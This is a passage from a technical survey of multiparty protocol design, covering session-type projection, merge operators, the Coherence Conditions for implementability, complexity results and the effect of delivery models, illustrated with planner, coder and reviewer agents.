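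*Bridging the Gap between Interaction- and Process-Oriented Choreographies* (Lanese, Guidi and colleagues, 2008) avoids this by giving each reading its own criterion. As Bravetti explains the approach, the sender criterion compares the global protocol with only the order of sends, the receiver criterion compares it with only the order of receives, and a combined criterion checks both. Two messages from one sender to different receivers pass the sender criterion but fail the receiver criterion, while two messages from different senders to one receiver pass the receiver criterion. If the receiver of M1 sends M2, the sequence meets all the criteria. *Amending Choreographies* (Lanese, Montesi and Zavattaro, 2013) uses this as its general condition for sequences.

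Desai and Singh's shipping example shows the drawback of a single standard. The shipper can enforce RR just by reading the order first. The protocol fails under RS, and to repair it, the customer would have to wait for confirmation that the shipper had received the order, which takes at least one more message. Desai and Singh accept that the looser interpretations may be good enough in some applications.

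RS is still a sensible default when the designer does not know the network, because a protocol that is strongly enactable under RS in a bag is at least weakly enactable under every reading in all the other models. Requiring every protocol to pass this test, however, would reject too many of them. Ideally the designer would choose a reading for each step, such as RR between Alice's cancellation and her reservation and SS elsewhere, but the definition by Ferrando and colleagues applies one reading to the whole protocol.

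*Branching Pomsets for Choreographies* (2022) describes weak sequencing, a reading of "then" that fits none of the four. Under weak sequencing, a role may start on the later part of a protocol as soon as it has finished its own share of the earlier part, whatever the other roles are doing. Message sequence charts order events in the same way. Weak sequencing amounts to SS when the messages have a common sender and to RR when they have a common receiver, but it imposes no order on messages between four different roles. If a designer writes the booking protocol in such a notation, the local protocols will match it perfectly, but Alice may still pay for the night at Bob's.

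## Deriving each agent's part by projection

The simple projection used so far copies every "or" into each role's local protocol without checking that the role can tell which branch to follow. Multiparty session types, which Honda, Yoshida and Carbone introduced in 2008, make this check part of projection. If a role cannot tell what to do next, projection fails and the designer has to change the protocol. *Less is More Revisited Association with Global Protocols and Multiparty Sessions* (Hou, Yoshida and Kuhn, 2024) reports that more than 25 programming languages and tools now support the method.

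### Global and local types

A global type is a global protocol written in a small formal grammar. The core of the grammar that Masters and Yoshida (2026) use in *What is a Good Projection?* is

G ::= p → q : {m₁.G₁, …, mₙ.Gₙ} | μt.G | t | end

The bars separate the four forms of a global type. In the first, role p sends role q one of the messages m₁ to mₙ, which all have different names, and the protocol continues with the part that follows the chosen message. If n is 1, this is an ordinary message and the braces are optional. The form μt.G starts a loop named t, and a later t jumps back to the start of that loop. The form "end" means the protocol is over.

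Local types have a matching grammar:

T ::= q!{m₁.T₁, …, mₙ.Tₙ} | p?{m₁.T₁, …, mₙ.Tₙ} | μt.T | t | end

With q!{…} the role chooses a message and sends it to q. With p?{…} it waits for p and follows whichever branch p's message belongs to. (Most papers write ⊕ and & for these.) The part of Alice's booking in which Carol checks her details becomes

μt. Alice → Carol : Info. Carol → Alice : {Wrong.t, Booked.end}

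A choice in this grammar always has one sender and one receiver. *Asynchronous Multiparty Session Type Implementability is Decidable* (Stutz, 2023) calls this directed choice and contrasts it with sender-driven choice, in which one role still decides but may send to a different receiver on each branch.

The dot between two messages means weak sequencing, so a session type for Alice's cancellation and reservation can be projected but does not prevent the extra charge.

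### The projection rules

Write G↾r for the projection of G onto role r. The rules follow the grammar:

- For p → q : {m₁.G₁, …, mₙ.Gₙ}, the result is q!{m₁.(G₁↾r), …, mₙ.(Gₙ↾r)} if r is the sender p.
- If r is the receiver q, the result is the same with p? in place of q!.
- If r is neither, the result is merge(G₁↾r, …, Gₙ↾r).
- For a loop μt.G, the result is μt.(G↾r) if r takes part in G, and "end" if it does not.
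- The forms t and "end" stay as they are.

For the loop above, the rules give the same local protocols as the simple projection, in the new notation. Alice's is `μt. Carol!Info. Carol?{Wrong.t, Booked.end}`, and Bob's is `end`.

Projection is hard when a role neither makes nor receives the choice. The merge operator has to combine that role's parts from the different branches into a single local type that the role can follow without knowing the choice. If there is only one branch, merging changes nothing, and the role skips a message between two other roles.

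Honda, Yoshida and Carbone used plain merge, which is defined only if the role's part is identical in every branch. Yoshida and colleagues later introduced full merge, which also allows some differences:

- Two receives from the same sender combine into one receive that accepts the messages of both. If a message occurs in both, the operator merges what follows it.
- Two sends combine only if they have the same receiver and offer the same messages. The operator merges what follows each message.
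- "End" combines only with "end".

Receives are less restricted than sends because a role can prepare for messages that may never come and learn which branch it is on from the one that does, while a role about to send can't learn its branch this way.

### Three protocols, two merge operators

Suppose a planner asks a coder for either a new feature or a fix, and the coder then sends its work to a reviewer:

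planner → coder : {Feature. coder → reviewer : Code.end, Fix. coder → reviewer : Code.end}

The reviewer is not involved in the choice and never learns what the planner asked for. It doesn't need to know, because its part is `coder?Code.end` on both branches. Plain merge therefore accepts the protocol and returns that part.

Now let the coder label its work, and let the planner get a verdict on new features only:

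planner → coder : {Feature. coder → reviewer : NewCode. reviewer → planner : Verdict.end, Fix. coder → reviewer : Patch.end}

The reviewer's two parts are coder?NewCode. planner!Verdict.end and coder?Patch.end. Plain merge rejects them because they differ. Full merge combines them into

coder?{NewCode. planner!Verdict.end, Patch.end}

Projecting onto the planner and coder doesn't require merging, because the planner makes the choice and the coder receives it. The planner's local type is coder!{Feature. reviewer?Verdict.end, Fix.end}, and the coder's is planner?{Feature. reviewer!NewCode.end, Fix. reviewer!Patch.end}.

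Finally, suppose the planner may tell the coder to skip the task, in which case it notifies the reviewer itself:

planner → coder : {Feature. coder → reviewer : Code.end, Skip. planner → reviewer : Notice.end}

The reviewer's parts are coder?Code.end and planner?Notice.end. Both merge operators reject this pair because the senders differ. The reviewer is still easy to implement correctly by having it wait for a message from either agent and stop once it has one. Only one message is sent to the reviewer in any run, so it cannot follow the wrong branch. The grammar above cannot express this wait, but Stutz's local types can.

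The restriction to one sender excludes some protocols that are broken, such as the earlier one in which r should hear from q first on one branch and from p first on the other. Telling broken protocols from correct ones requires knowing which other messages may be in transit, but the merge operators compare only the local types. Stutz names one projection of the classical kind, by Majumdar and colleagues, that handles choices with several senders or receivers.

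Dropping the notice would not help, because the reviewer's parts would then be coder?Code.end and "end", which none of the merge operators here can combine. A role that may still be needed on one branch has to receive a message on every branch.

### When the choice decides whether to loop

A protocol for estimating π in *Sound and Complete Characterisations of Liveness by Multiparty Global Protocols* (Pischke and Yoshida, 2026) shows a different obstacle. In each round, a manager sends two workers the message *map* and a random number x. Each worker computes 4√(1 − x²) and sends the result to a reducer, which sends the manager either *cont* or *stop*. After *cont*, a new round starts, and after *stop*, the manager sends *stop* to both workers.

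A worker is not involved in the reducer's choice, so projection has to merge the worker's parts from the two branches. The part is t, the jump back to the start, after *cont* and manager?stop.end after *stop*. Full merge as defined so far cannot combine a jump with a receive, so projection fails, although the worker only has to wait for the manager's next message.

An inductive projection works through the written text of the type in this way. A coinductive projection treats a loop as the endless repetition it stands for, so it can replace t with the start of the loop, where the worker waits for *map*. Full merge can then combine this with waiting for *stop*.

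A designer with an inductive tool can often get the same result by rewriting the protocol. If the first round comes before the loop and the loop begins with the reducer's decision, the worker's parts begin with manager?map and manager?stop, which full merge accepts directly. The rewritten protocol allows the same runs as the original. Masters and Yoshida show the same effect with a guessing game from Li and colleagues, which the full inductive projection rejects in its original form but accepts once the loops start elsewhere.

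### What a typed program cannot do

After projection, a type checker compares each agent's program with its local type. If every program passes, no agent receives a message it isn't prepared for, and the group cannot deadlock.

Liveness, which means progress for each agent, is a stronger property than deadlock freedom. It requires that every message sent is eventually received and that every waiting agent eventually receives a message. For example, Pischke and Yoshida change the π protocol so that the workers report to the manager, which contacts the reducer only after stopping. If the manager never stops, the reducer waits forever while the other agents keep working.

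The usual remedy is to require the global type to be balanced, meaning that from any point in the protocol, every role that could still act must do so within a bounded number of steps, whichever branches the others choose. Masters and Yoshida prove that programs typed against a balanced global type are live, given fair scheduling. They also prove that the inductive projections accept only balanced types. Coinductive projections accept some unbalanced types too, so their users have to check balance separately.

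The checker allows subtyping, which means a program may accept more messages than its local type lists and may leave out some of the choices the type allows it as a sender. In the π example, a manager that can also handle a *crash* message passes the check, and so does a reducer that always stops after one round. The projected local types together allow exactly the runs of the global type, but the programs may produce fewer. Type-checking the programs therefore gives refinement, as defined earlier, but not full protocol fidelity.

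All of this depends on what researchers assume about the network, which is usually either synchronous communication or reliable peer-to-peer FIFO, where no messages are lost or duplicated. Ribeiro, Proença and Florido (2025) include an unordered model in *CoMPSeT*, their tool for animating session types under different communication models, but call it atypical in this literature.

The assumption matters even for two agents. Suppose the planner sends the coder any number of items and then says it has finished:

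μt. planner → coder : {Item.t, Done.end}

Every projection described here accepts this protocol, and it works over FIFO channels. If the channel is an unordered bag, Done may overtake the last Item, and the coder then stops and leaves that Item as an orphan message. The web deployment with two servers, in which Correction overtook Draft, could cause this failure. Separate versions of session types handle crashed agents.

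### A true theorem with faulty proofs

The safety guarantee depends on subject reduction, the theorem that a well-typed system stays well typed after each step. Proving it requires a property that holds at the start and is preserved by every step. Several papers used consistency as this property. A system is consistent if, for any two roles, the parts of their local types that concern each other are mirror images, with a receive for every send.

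Plain merge guarantees consistency, but full merge does not. In the protocol with the verdict, the planner waits for the reviewer's Verdict after sending Feature but not after sending Fix. The planner makes this choice by sending a message to the coder, so the deletion removes the choice. The result is undefined because the planner would have to both wait for Verdict and do nothing. Hou and colleagues' counterexample has the same structure.

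Scalas and Yoshida pointed out in 2019 that published proofs for full merge had relied on consistency anyway. They proposed a bottom-up method without global types, in which a designer writes the local types directly or a tool infers them from the programs. A model checker then explores every state that the local types can reach together to test whether the combination is safe. The older method, which starts from a global type, became known as top-down.

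Bottom-up checking accepts many protocols for which the consistency argument fails, and can test only the property the designer needs. But the number of combined states can grow exponentially with the number of roles, as Castro-Perez, Ferreira and Jongmans (2025) note in *A Synthetic Reconstruction of Multiparty Session Types (with Appendix)*. With unbounded FIFO queues, whether the property holds is undecidable, like most questions about communicating state machines. The designer also no longer has a single description of what the group should do.

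Hou and colleagues show that full merge is sound and only the proofs were wrong, although some later papers took the discovery to mean that full merge was unsound. They replace consistency with association, which requires each role's current type to be a subtype of its projection from one shared global type. Whenever the local types take a step, the global type can take the same step and the two remain associated, so the roles no longer need to match in pairs.

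Castro-Perez and colleagues drop local types and check each program directly against the global type. They verified their proofs in the Agda proof assistant, but Masters and Yoshida report two apparent counterexamples. One uses a program with two different branches for the same incoming message, which the notation of Castro-Perez and colleagues seems to rule out. The other, which is harder to dismiss, involves a loop in which two pairs of roles can advance at different speeds.

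### Which projections are sound

A projection is sound if the local types it produces are always correct, and complete if it succeeds whenever correct ones exist. Masters and Yoshida give general conditions for soundness, so researchers need not prove subject reduction for each new projection. In outline, the conditions require that a role absent from the protocol does nothing, that every global step has a matching local step, and that a role's type remains valid when others act without it. They also require that if one role can send a message to another that is waiting for it, the global type allows that message.

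They prove that eight standard projections meet these conditions for synchronous communication and for peer-to-peer FIFO. The eight are the combinations of three choices: plain or full merge, inductive or coinductive, and with or without an operator for running separate conversations in parallel.

Coinductive projections need an extra restriction. Suppose p keeps sending q either Again or Stop, and r sends s a Report after Stop. Since r's only task is the report, a coinductive projection can give r the local type s!Report.end. But if p sends Again forever, the global protocol never reaches the report, but r sends it anyway. The restriction, a weaker form of balance, rules out such protocols.

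Masters and Yoshida also find that four published projections fail, all using merge operators between plain and full. One kind of operator combines different messages only at the first receive, and the other only if the two sets of messages have nothing in common. In a simplified account of the counterexample, two roles each pick a bit, and a third role receives a fixed message followed by the exclusive or of the bits. At first, the third role's part is the same whatever the first bit is, because the second bit could still make the result 0 or 1. Once the second bit is known, the parts differ, but only after the fixed message, where neither operator can combine them. The protocol therefore stops being projectable after one step, which breaks subject reduction.

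The programs in this example still run safely, because full merge is sound and gives them the same local types. The error is in the guarantee. Masters and Yoshida say that switching to full merge corrects all four papers.

### How far they reach

The table applies four of the sound projections to the protocols discussed above.

| Projection | Verdict on features only | π protocol as first written | π protocol rewritten | Reviewer with two possible senders |
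|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain inductive | no | no | no | no |
| Full inductive | yes | no | yes | no |
| Plain coinductive | no | no | no | no |
| Full coinductive | yes | yes | yes | no |

Because designers can rewrite protocols, Masters and Yoshida count a protocol as covered if the projection accepts at least one equivalent version. By this measure, coinductive projections still cover more protocols than inductive ones. Adding the parallel operator lets inductive projections cover more protocols, such as one where two pairs of roles each run their own loop, but does not expand what coinductive projections cover.

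Pischke and Yoshida compare programs instead of protocols, and prove that top-down typing accepts exactly the same live programs as bottom-up typing, contrary to a common belief that it accepts fewer. Their proof constructs a global type from the local types. An algorithm runs the local types together on a fair schedule, records each message, and closes a loop when the system returns to an earlier state. The result holds for synchronous communication and requires subtyping, balanced global types and the full coinductive projection.

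This completeness result covers only programs that the theory can express. It cannot express a reviewer that listens to the coder and the planner at once, so the result does not help with the third protocol. Pischke and Yoshida say that top-down checking takes little computation, and they found it was often faster than a bottom-up model checker on examples from the literature. But the equality requires the full coinductive projection, which Masters and Yoshida call intractable in the worst case.

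Masters and Yoshida recommend the plain coinductive projection with the parallel operator as a compromise, arguing that with subtyping it can type the same programs as the full one. This works by typing the programs against a looser protocol. For example, if the planner never gets a verdict, the designer can let the coder send either NewCode or Patch after either request. The reviewer's part is then the same on both branches, and the original coder still passes. However, a coder that labels every new feature a patch also passes, which the designer wanted to exclude.

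When the protocol includes the verdict, the trick appears to fail altogether. After Feature, the looser protocol lets the coder send either NewCode, which leads to a verdict, or Patch, which does not. The planner cannot see which one the coder sent, so plain merge would have to combine waiting for a verdict with stopping. The claim that plain and full coinductive projection type the same programs seems too strong for this reason.

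Most toolkits, including those for Scribble, offer only the full inductive projection. This is enough for many protocols if the designer is willing to move the start of a loop. None of the eight projections accepts the protocol in which the reviewer hears from either the coder or the planner, even though its correct local protocols can be written in a few lines.

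## An exact test for whether local parts can exist

When a merge operator rejects a protocol, the designer cannot tell whether the protocol is broken or the operator is too weak. An exact test would reject a protocol only if no suitable local protocols exist. Such a test is available for protocols with sender-driven choice whose agents communicate over peer-to-peer FIFO channels.

The test starts from a state machine for the whole group, in which each transition is one complete message. *Characterizing Implementability of Global Protocols with Infinite States and Data* places three requirements on this machine. Each choice must be sender-driven, and no two of its branches may begin with the same message to the same receiver. No message may follow an end state. Every other reachable state must have a next message, so that the protocol doesn't itself specify a deadlock.

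### Tracking what a role cannot see

Li and colleagues build a candidate machine for each role in two steps, both standard in automata theory. The protocol with two possible senders, which all the merge operators rejected, is small enough to show how this works:

planner → coder : {Feature. coder → reviewer : Code.end, Skip. planner → reviewer : Notice.end}

It has four global states:

- Start: nobody has sent anything.
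- Asked: the planner has sent Feature, and Code comes next.
- Skipped: the planner has sent Skip, and Notice comes next.
- Done: the protocol is over.

The first step, erasure, produces a version of the protocol for each role. It keeps all the states and transitions but deletes the label of every message that the role neither sends nor receives, and marks each remaining label as a send or a receive. In the reviewer's version, the moves from Start to Asked and from Start to Skipped become silent, so the group can change state without the reviewer noticing.

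The second step, the subset construction, turns this into a machine the reviewer can follow. Each state of the new machine is the set of global states that the group might be in, given what the role has seen. The first set contains Start and everything that silent moves can reach from it. After each event, one collects the states that the event can lead to and again adds whatever silent moves can reach. A set that contains Done counts as an end state. For the three roles this gives:

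| Role | Where the group might be | What the role can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Start | send Feature → {Asked, Done}, or send Skip → {Skipped} |
| Planner | Skipped | send Notice → {Done} |
| Coder | Start | receive Feature → {Asked}, or receive Skip → {Skipped, Done} |
| Coder | Asked | send Code → {Done} |
| Reviewer | Start, Asked or Skipped | receive Code → {Done}, or receive Notice → {Done} |

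The reviewer waits for whichever message comes, which is what a sensible programmer would have written. The planner stops after sending Feature, although it can't tell whether the coder has delivered yet.

The construction also handles a reviewer that gets no message after Skip. The reviewer's first set then contains Done, so the reviewer starts in an end state from which it can still receive Code. Local types cannot express this, because "end" rules out any further message. Such a run is complete under the formal definition, but the reviewer never learns that no more messages are coming. A real program would have to keep listening or use another rule for shutting down.

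Tracking sets can recover information that no single message carries. In a protocol that Li and colleagues call odd-even, p picks one of two branches by what it sends q. On the first branch, q forwards a message o to r. Both branches then enter the same loop, in which q sends r two more o messages per round. When the loop ends, r must tell p which branch p chose. The number of o messages r has received is odd on the first branch and even on the second, and the subset construction produces a machine for r that switches between the two possibilities with each message. According to Li and colleagues, no earlier projection could handle this protocol.

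The candidates can always perform every run that the global protocol allows, so the test only has to check whether they can also perform any other run or get stuck.

### The three Coherence Conditions

In 2023, Li and colleagues checked the states of the candidate machines. The 2024 paper checks the global protocol itself, so nobody has to build the machines first. Its three requirements, called the Coherence Conditions, all concern pairs of global states that a role cannot tell apart. Two states s and s′ are indistinguishable to role p if there are paths from the start to s and to s′ on which p's own events are the same and in the same order.

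**Send Coherence** requires that any send possible in one state is also possible in every state the role cannot tell apart from it. If p can send m to q in s, and s′ is indistinguishable from s to p, then some path from s′ must reach a transition p → q : m without any earlier step that involves p. The following protocol fails:

planner → coder : {Feature. reviewer → coder : LongChecklist.end, Fix. reviewer → coder : ShortChecklist.end}

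The reviewer has the same problem as role r in the deadlocking protocol from the introduction. It has seen nothing on either branch, and after Fix no path leads to LongChecklist. The protocol would still fail if the Fix branch ended without a checklist, because the reviewer could not send one after the protocol had ended.

**Receive Coherence** requires that when a role may receive from two different senders and one sender's message is due first, the other's is not available too early. Suppose q receives m from p in s and m′ from another role r in s′, and q cannot tell s from s′. Then, on every continuation of the branch where m′ comes first, m must not be able to reach the front of the channel from p before q takes its next step. Two messages from the same sender need no such rule, because only one can be at the front of their shared channel.

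This condition rules out the protocol from the introduction in which one role must hear from two others in an order that depends on the branch. With a planner, a coder and a reviewer it becomes:

planner → coder : {Feature. coder → reviewer : Code. planner → reviewer : Brief.end, Fix. planner → reviewer : Brief. coder → reviewer : Code.end}

After Feature, the reviewer should read Code first, but Brief may already be waiting.

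To detect this, the algorithm follows the protocol from the point where Code is due and keeps a list of roles that cannot act until the reviewer does. The list starts with only the reviewer. Whenever a role on the list sends the next message, the algorithm adds the receiver. Here the next sender is the planner, which is not on the list, so Brief can arrive early and the condition fails. If the reviewer instead sends the planner Ready between Code and Brief, the planner joins the list, because the reviewer cannot send Ready before it has read Code. Brief then cannot arrive early. Li and colleagues repair their version of the protocol by adding such a confirmation to each branch.

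**No Mixed Choice** requires that a role is never unsure whether to send or to receive. There must be no two states, indistinguishable to p, such that p sends in one and receives in the other. This excludes a variant of the coder's dilemma that decision structures concealed, in which the planner begins in one of two ways:

- planner → coder : Draft, then coder → planner : Code
- planner → reviewer : Notice, then coder → planner : Code

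The coder has to wait on the first branch and send at once on the second.

Li and colleagues gave only two conditions in 2023 because they thought the ban on mixed choice followed from their condition on sends. The coder's protocol is a counterexample. It meets the condition on sends because, at the start, the coder may still get to send Code if the planner chooses Notice. It also meets the condition on receives, since no role ever receives messages from more than one sender. Yet the coder can send Code just before the planner sends Draft, and no permitted run contains those two events in that order. The later paper closes this gap with a separate third condition.

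### Why no other machines could do better

A broken condition rules out every possible set of local machines, not only the candidates, as the proof in the 2024 paper shows. In outline, suppose Send Coherence fails because p can send m in s but not in s′, and suppose some machines implement the protocol anyway.

1. The protocol allows a run that reaches s and continues with p sending m. The machines must be able to produce it, so p's machine can send m after the events it has seen.
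2. The protocol also allows a run that reaches s′. The other machines must be able to play their parts in it, and p's events are the same as before.
3. In this second run, p's machine can therefore send m as well. Nothing can stop it, because a send on this network never has to wait for another role.

No permitted run begins with the resulting sequence of events. The group then either deadlocks or continues and produces a run that the designer excluded.

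Similar arguments apply to the other conditions. If Receive Coherence fails, then in some run both messages are at the front of their channels, and the receiver's machine must be able to accept either. If a role has a mixed choice, it can send when it should have waited. These arguments rely only on what a role has seen, so replacing its program with a more capable one, such as a language model, makes no difference. The role would have to learn the branch from outside the protocol's messages.

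If all three conditions hold, the candidates work. The proof shows that whatever the candidates have done so far, at least one run of the global protocol agrees with every role's record. A send can rule out some of these runs, but Send Coherence ensures that others remain. A receive rules out no more of them, because the matching send already ruled out any run that the receiver now rules out. The group therefore always has a permitted way to continue. A protocol is therefore implementable exactly when its candidates implement it, so if they fail, a designer need not look for others.

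In a two-role protocol, each role either sends or receives every message, so it can always tell the global states apart. Every two-role protocol that meets the initial requirements is therefore implementable on FIFO channels.

Li and colleagues note that the resulting machines also avoid orphan messages and unspecified receptions. In runs that never end, guaranteeing that every message is eventually received requires fair scheduling, since otherwise the network could run one sender forever.

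### What the test costs

In 2023, Stutz gave the first proof that the problem is decidable for sender-driven choice. The proof assumed that the protocol could always still terminate, and its decision procedure could need memory exponential in the size of the protocol. Li and colleagues dropped this assumption and showed that polynomial memory is enough.

The 2024 paper then proved the problem co-NP-complete. Every broken protocol has a short proof of its fault that a program can check quickly, but finding that proof may take exponential time in the worst case (unless P = NP). The difficulty comes from Receive Coherence, because the algorithm may have to try many paths, each of which can block a different set of roles. The other two conditions can be checked in polynomial time by searching for pairs of states.

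These worst cases seem to be rare in practice. Li and colleagues wrote a prototype of the 2023 method in about 700 lines of Python and ran it on protocols from the literature and some of their own. Most runs took a few milliseconds at most. The slowest, on a logging protocol with 13 roles, took 71.5 milliseconds. The prototype accepted every implementable protocol they tried, including four that the earlier projection by Majumdar and colleagues rejected. But the protocols were small, with at most 81 states and transitions.

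Building the machines can be harder than testing whether they exist. Li and colleagues describe a protocol in which one role sends another a string of letters, a or b, and the receiver must reply with the kth letter from the end. The string's length isn't fixed in advance, so the receiver has to store the last k letters, which takes at least 2^k states. The size of the global protocol grows only in proportion to k.

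Message contents can also affect whether a protocol is implementable. The 2024 paper gives an example in which two bidders share the cost of a book, but the seller tells only the first bidder the price. If the second bidder has to announce when their bids cover the price, the protocol is not implementable, because the second bidder can't know when they do. The paper makes another protocol implementable without adding a message. It restricts which numbers a role may send, so that the receiver can tell which branch was taken from whether a number is odd or even. This works only if the protocol guarantees the pattern, so it isn't enough for a sender to usually follow it.

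The Coherence Conditions remain exact for protocols with unlimited data, such as arbitrary prices, but no algorithm can check them in every case. If the data consist of a fixed number of true-or-false variables, checking the conditions is decidable again and PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory.

### Where no algorithm can decide

High-level message sequence charts, which combine simple charts with branches and loops, can describe protocols that are not sender-driven. Lohrey proved that implementability is undecidable for these charts in general. Alur, Etessami and Yannakakis showed that a weaker version, which lets the local machines deadlock, is undecidable even for some restricted charts on which the deadlock-free version is decidable.

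A loop can make local parts impossible when it involves groups of roles that do not communicate with each other. *High-Level Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Fortin and Gastin, 2025) gives the example of a loop in which one role sends a message to a second, and a third sends a message to a fourth. Every finished run must contain equally many messages of each kind. The two pairs never communicate, so they cannot compare their counts, and finite machines cannot keep the counts equal without doing so.

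Researchers have therefore looked for restrictions on loops that make the problem decidable. In bounded charts, the messages in each loop connect its roles strongly, so following messages in the direction they travel can lead from any role to any other. Globally cooperative charts need only a weak connection, which ignores direction but still excludes the two separate pairs. Lohrey proved that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete for both classes, so any general algorithm needs exponential memory on some inputs. The complexity is lower if every two consecutive messages share a role.

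| Protocols | Cost of deciding implementability |
|---|---|
| High-level charts in general | undecidable |
| Bounded charts | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Globally cooperative charts | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Charts whose consecutive messages share a role | PSPACE-complete |
| Finite protocols with sender-driven choice | co-NP-complete |
| The same, written with true-or-false variables | PSPACE-complete |
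| Sender-driven choice with unlimited data | undecidable |
| Global types without sender-driven choice | undecidable |

To prove decidability, Stutz considered global session types with sender-driven choice that can always still terminate, and showed that every implementable one corresponds to a globally cooperative chart. An algorithm can therefore reject any of these types whose chart is not globally cooperative and apply Lohrey's procedure to the rest.

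The last row of the table matters most to a designer, because dropping sender-driven choice is tempting but, as Li and Wies point out, makes implementability undecidable again. Li and Stutz (2026) prove in *Global Protocols under Rendezvous Synchrony* that implementability is also undecidable in general under synchronous communication, although it can be decided in at most exponential time for a class that covers the sender-driven protocols of earlier work.

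Stutz also considered relaxing the order in which a role must process its messages. A network may deliver messages from different senders in any order, but the standard definition makes the receiver process them in the order the protocol specifies. If the receiver could process them as they arrived, it might spend less time waiting, and some protocols that fail the standard test would become implementable. However, whether a protocol is implementable under this relaxed definition is also undecidable.

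Many individual cases remain easy all the same. Suppose a planner may cancel a task at any moment until the coder delivers it. The choice between planner → coder : Cancel and coder → planner : Code is nonlocal, so it fails on a FIFO network. The designer can make the choice sender-driven by having the coder report regularly:

μt. coder → planner : {Code.end, Progress. planner → coder : {Continue.t, Cancel.end}}

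This version is implementable because it has only two roles and meets the initial requirements. However, the planner can cancel only when the coder reports, so if the coder works for an hour between reports, the planner cannot stop it during that hour.

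## How the answer changes with the delivery model

The exact test for implementability was designed for peer-to-peer FIFO channels, but many groups of agents communicate differently, for example through one mailbox per agent or through push notifications that arrive in any order. Moving to a stricter network can repair a protocol, but it can also break one by ruling out the only step that would have let a waiting agent continue. Di Giusto and colleagues show this in their 2025 paper on realisability with two small protocols, G1 and G2. G1 works under peer-to-peer FIFO but fails with mailboxes, and G2 does the reverse.

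### A message stuck behind another

With its roles renamed, G1 is

planner → reviewer : Brief, then coder → reviewer : Code.

The planner sends Brief to the reviewer and the coder sends Code, but neither knows when the other sends. The reviewer reads Brief and then Code. Suppose the coder sends first. Under peer-to-peer FIFO the two messages are in separate queues, so the reviewer can leave Code in its queue until it has read Brief, and the run finishes as Code!, Brief!, Brief?, Code?.

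With a mailbox, Code is at the front of the reviewer's only queue. The reviewer cannot accept Code yet and cannot reach Brief behind it, so the run stops permanently after Code!, Brief!. Changing the reviewer's program would not help, because a reviewer that also accepted Code first would avoid getting stuck but would read the messages in an order that the protocol excludes.

One global queue causes the same deadlock. A one-slot buffer also causes it, because Code fills the slot and the planner cannot send Brief. The protocol works with synchronous communication because the coder cannot send Code until the reviewer is ready to receive it.

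The deadlock requires that the reviewer can read only the message at the front of its queue. Erlang's receive statement can skip messages that do not match and leave them in the mailbox, so an Erlang program can avoid the deadlock.

### Whether a stuck run counts

G1 has the same shape as the shipping protocol. Ferrando and colleagues rate the shipping protocol as strongly enactable with mailboxes under SS, which orders the two sends, and under RR, which orders the two receipts. Di Giusto and colleagues reject G1. Both verdicts are correct, because the 2019 definition that Ferrando and colleagues use compares only complete orders. The table shows how that definition leads to their rating.

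| Complete order | Agents can produce it | Mailbox allows it | SS | RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief!, Brief?, Code!, Code? | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Brief!, Code!, Brief?, Code? | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Brief!, Code!, Code?, Brief? | no | no | yes | no |
| Code!, Brief!, Brief?, Code? | yes | no | no | yes |
| Code!, Brief!, Code?, Brief? | no | yes | no | no |
| Code!, Code?, Brief!, Brief? | no | yes | no | no |

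The agents can produce only the first two of the orders that the mailbox allows. Both readings permit exactly those two, so the protocol passes. The comparison leaves out the stuck run, Code!, Brief!, because it could continue only as the fourth row, which the mailbox forbids, or the fifth, which the reviewer refuses.

The protocol fails under peer-to-peer FIFO because a run in which the coder sends first can still finish, and so counts against it. Under SS that run deadlocks, which improves the result because a run that never finishes isn't counted.

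The 2025 definition also requires that the agents can extend every partial run they reach to a complete one. Enforcement needs this condition because a monitor must allow or block each message as it comes, before anyone knows whether the run will finish. The coder's monitor allows Code because the coder's local protocol permits it, and nobody can take the message back afterwards. When the reviewer then waits forever, no monitor has a violation to report. Comparing complete orders is better suited to checking the logs of finished conversations.

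The older definition has the advantage of letting the designer choose what "before" means. Di Giusto and colleagues, like Li and Wies, check only that each role's own events come in the right order, so neither test would catch Alice's extra charge. To enforce a rule like the rental platform's, a designer needs both a reading of "before" that expresses the rule and the condition that partial runs can finish.

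### A choice that only the order reveals

G2 resembles the earlier protocol in which the reviewer should read Code first after Feature and Brief first after Fix. It has one more message on each branch, Delivered or Go:

planner → coder : {Feature. coder → reviewer : Code. coder → planner : Delivered. planner → reviewer : Brief.end, Fix. planner → reviewer : Brief. planner → coder : Go. coder → reviewer : Code.end}

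The extra message ensures that the second agent to write to the reviewer does so only after the first has sent its message. The reviewer receives no information about the branch.

Under peer-to-peer FIFO this isn't enough. If the planner chooses Fix and Brief is slow, the following run is possible:

Fix!, Fix?, Brief!, Go!, Go?, Code!, Code?, Brief?

The planner and the coder are on the Fix branch, but the reviewer has read the messages in the order meant for Feature. Its machine must allow this order, because after Feature the reviewer has to read Code first.

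A mailbox prevents this run. Brief enters the reviewer's queue before Code, so the reviewer can take whatever is at the front. Causal delivery has the same effect, because the planner sends Brief before Go and the coder sends Code only after reading Go, so Brief causally precedes Code. With senderboxes, Go is behind Brief in the planner's outgoing queue, so the coder cannot read Go or send Code until the reviewer has taken Brief.

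| Delivery model | G1 | G2 |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | works | works |
| One-slot buffer | deadlocks | works |
| One global queue | deadlocks | works |
| Senderbox | works | works |
| Mailbox | deadlocks | works |
| Causal | works | works |
| Peer-to-peer FIFO | works | reviewer may mix up the branches |
| Bag | works | reviewer may mix up the branches |

A mailbox makes the reviewer read messages in the order the others sent them. In G2, the reviewer's next action depends on that order. In G1, the order results only from timing, and the reviewer should be free to ignore it.

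### Repairing a task scheduler

Li and Wies use a larger example to show that a repair for one network may not work on another. A scheduler gives a task to worker 1, gives it to worker 2, or sends half to each. Worker 2 does each job at once and returns the result. Worker 1 can do the same, or it can pass work on to worker 2. The difficulty comes from two runs, shown here without the replies to the scheduler:

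- Worker 1 gets the whole task and passes on half: scheduler → worker 1 : Full, then worker 1 → worker 2 : Half.
- Each worker gets half and worker 1 passes its half on: scheduler → worker 1 : Half, then scheduler → worker 2 : Half, then worker 1 → worker 2 : Half.

Suppose worker 2 has received only a Half from worker 1. If the scheduler gave worker 1 the whole task, worker 2 should do the job and reply, because waiting leads to a deadlock. If the scheduler split the task, worker 2 should first wait for the scheduler's own Half, which may still be on its way, because replying immediately breaks the protocol. Switching to another asynchronous network does not help, because nothing makes worker 1 wait until the scheduler has written to worker 2.

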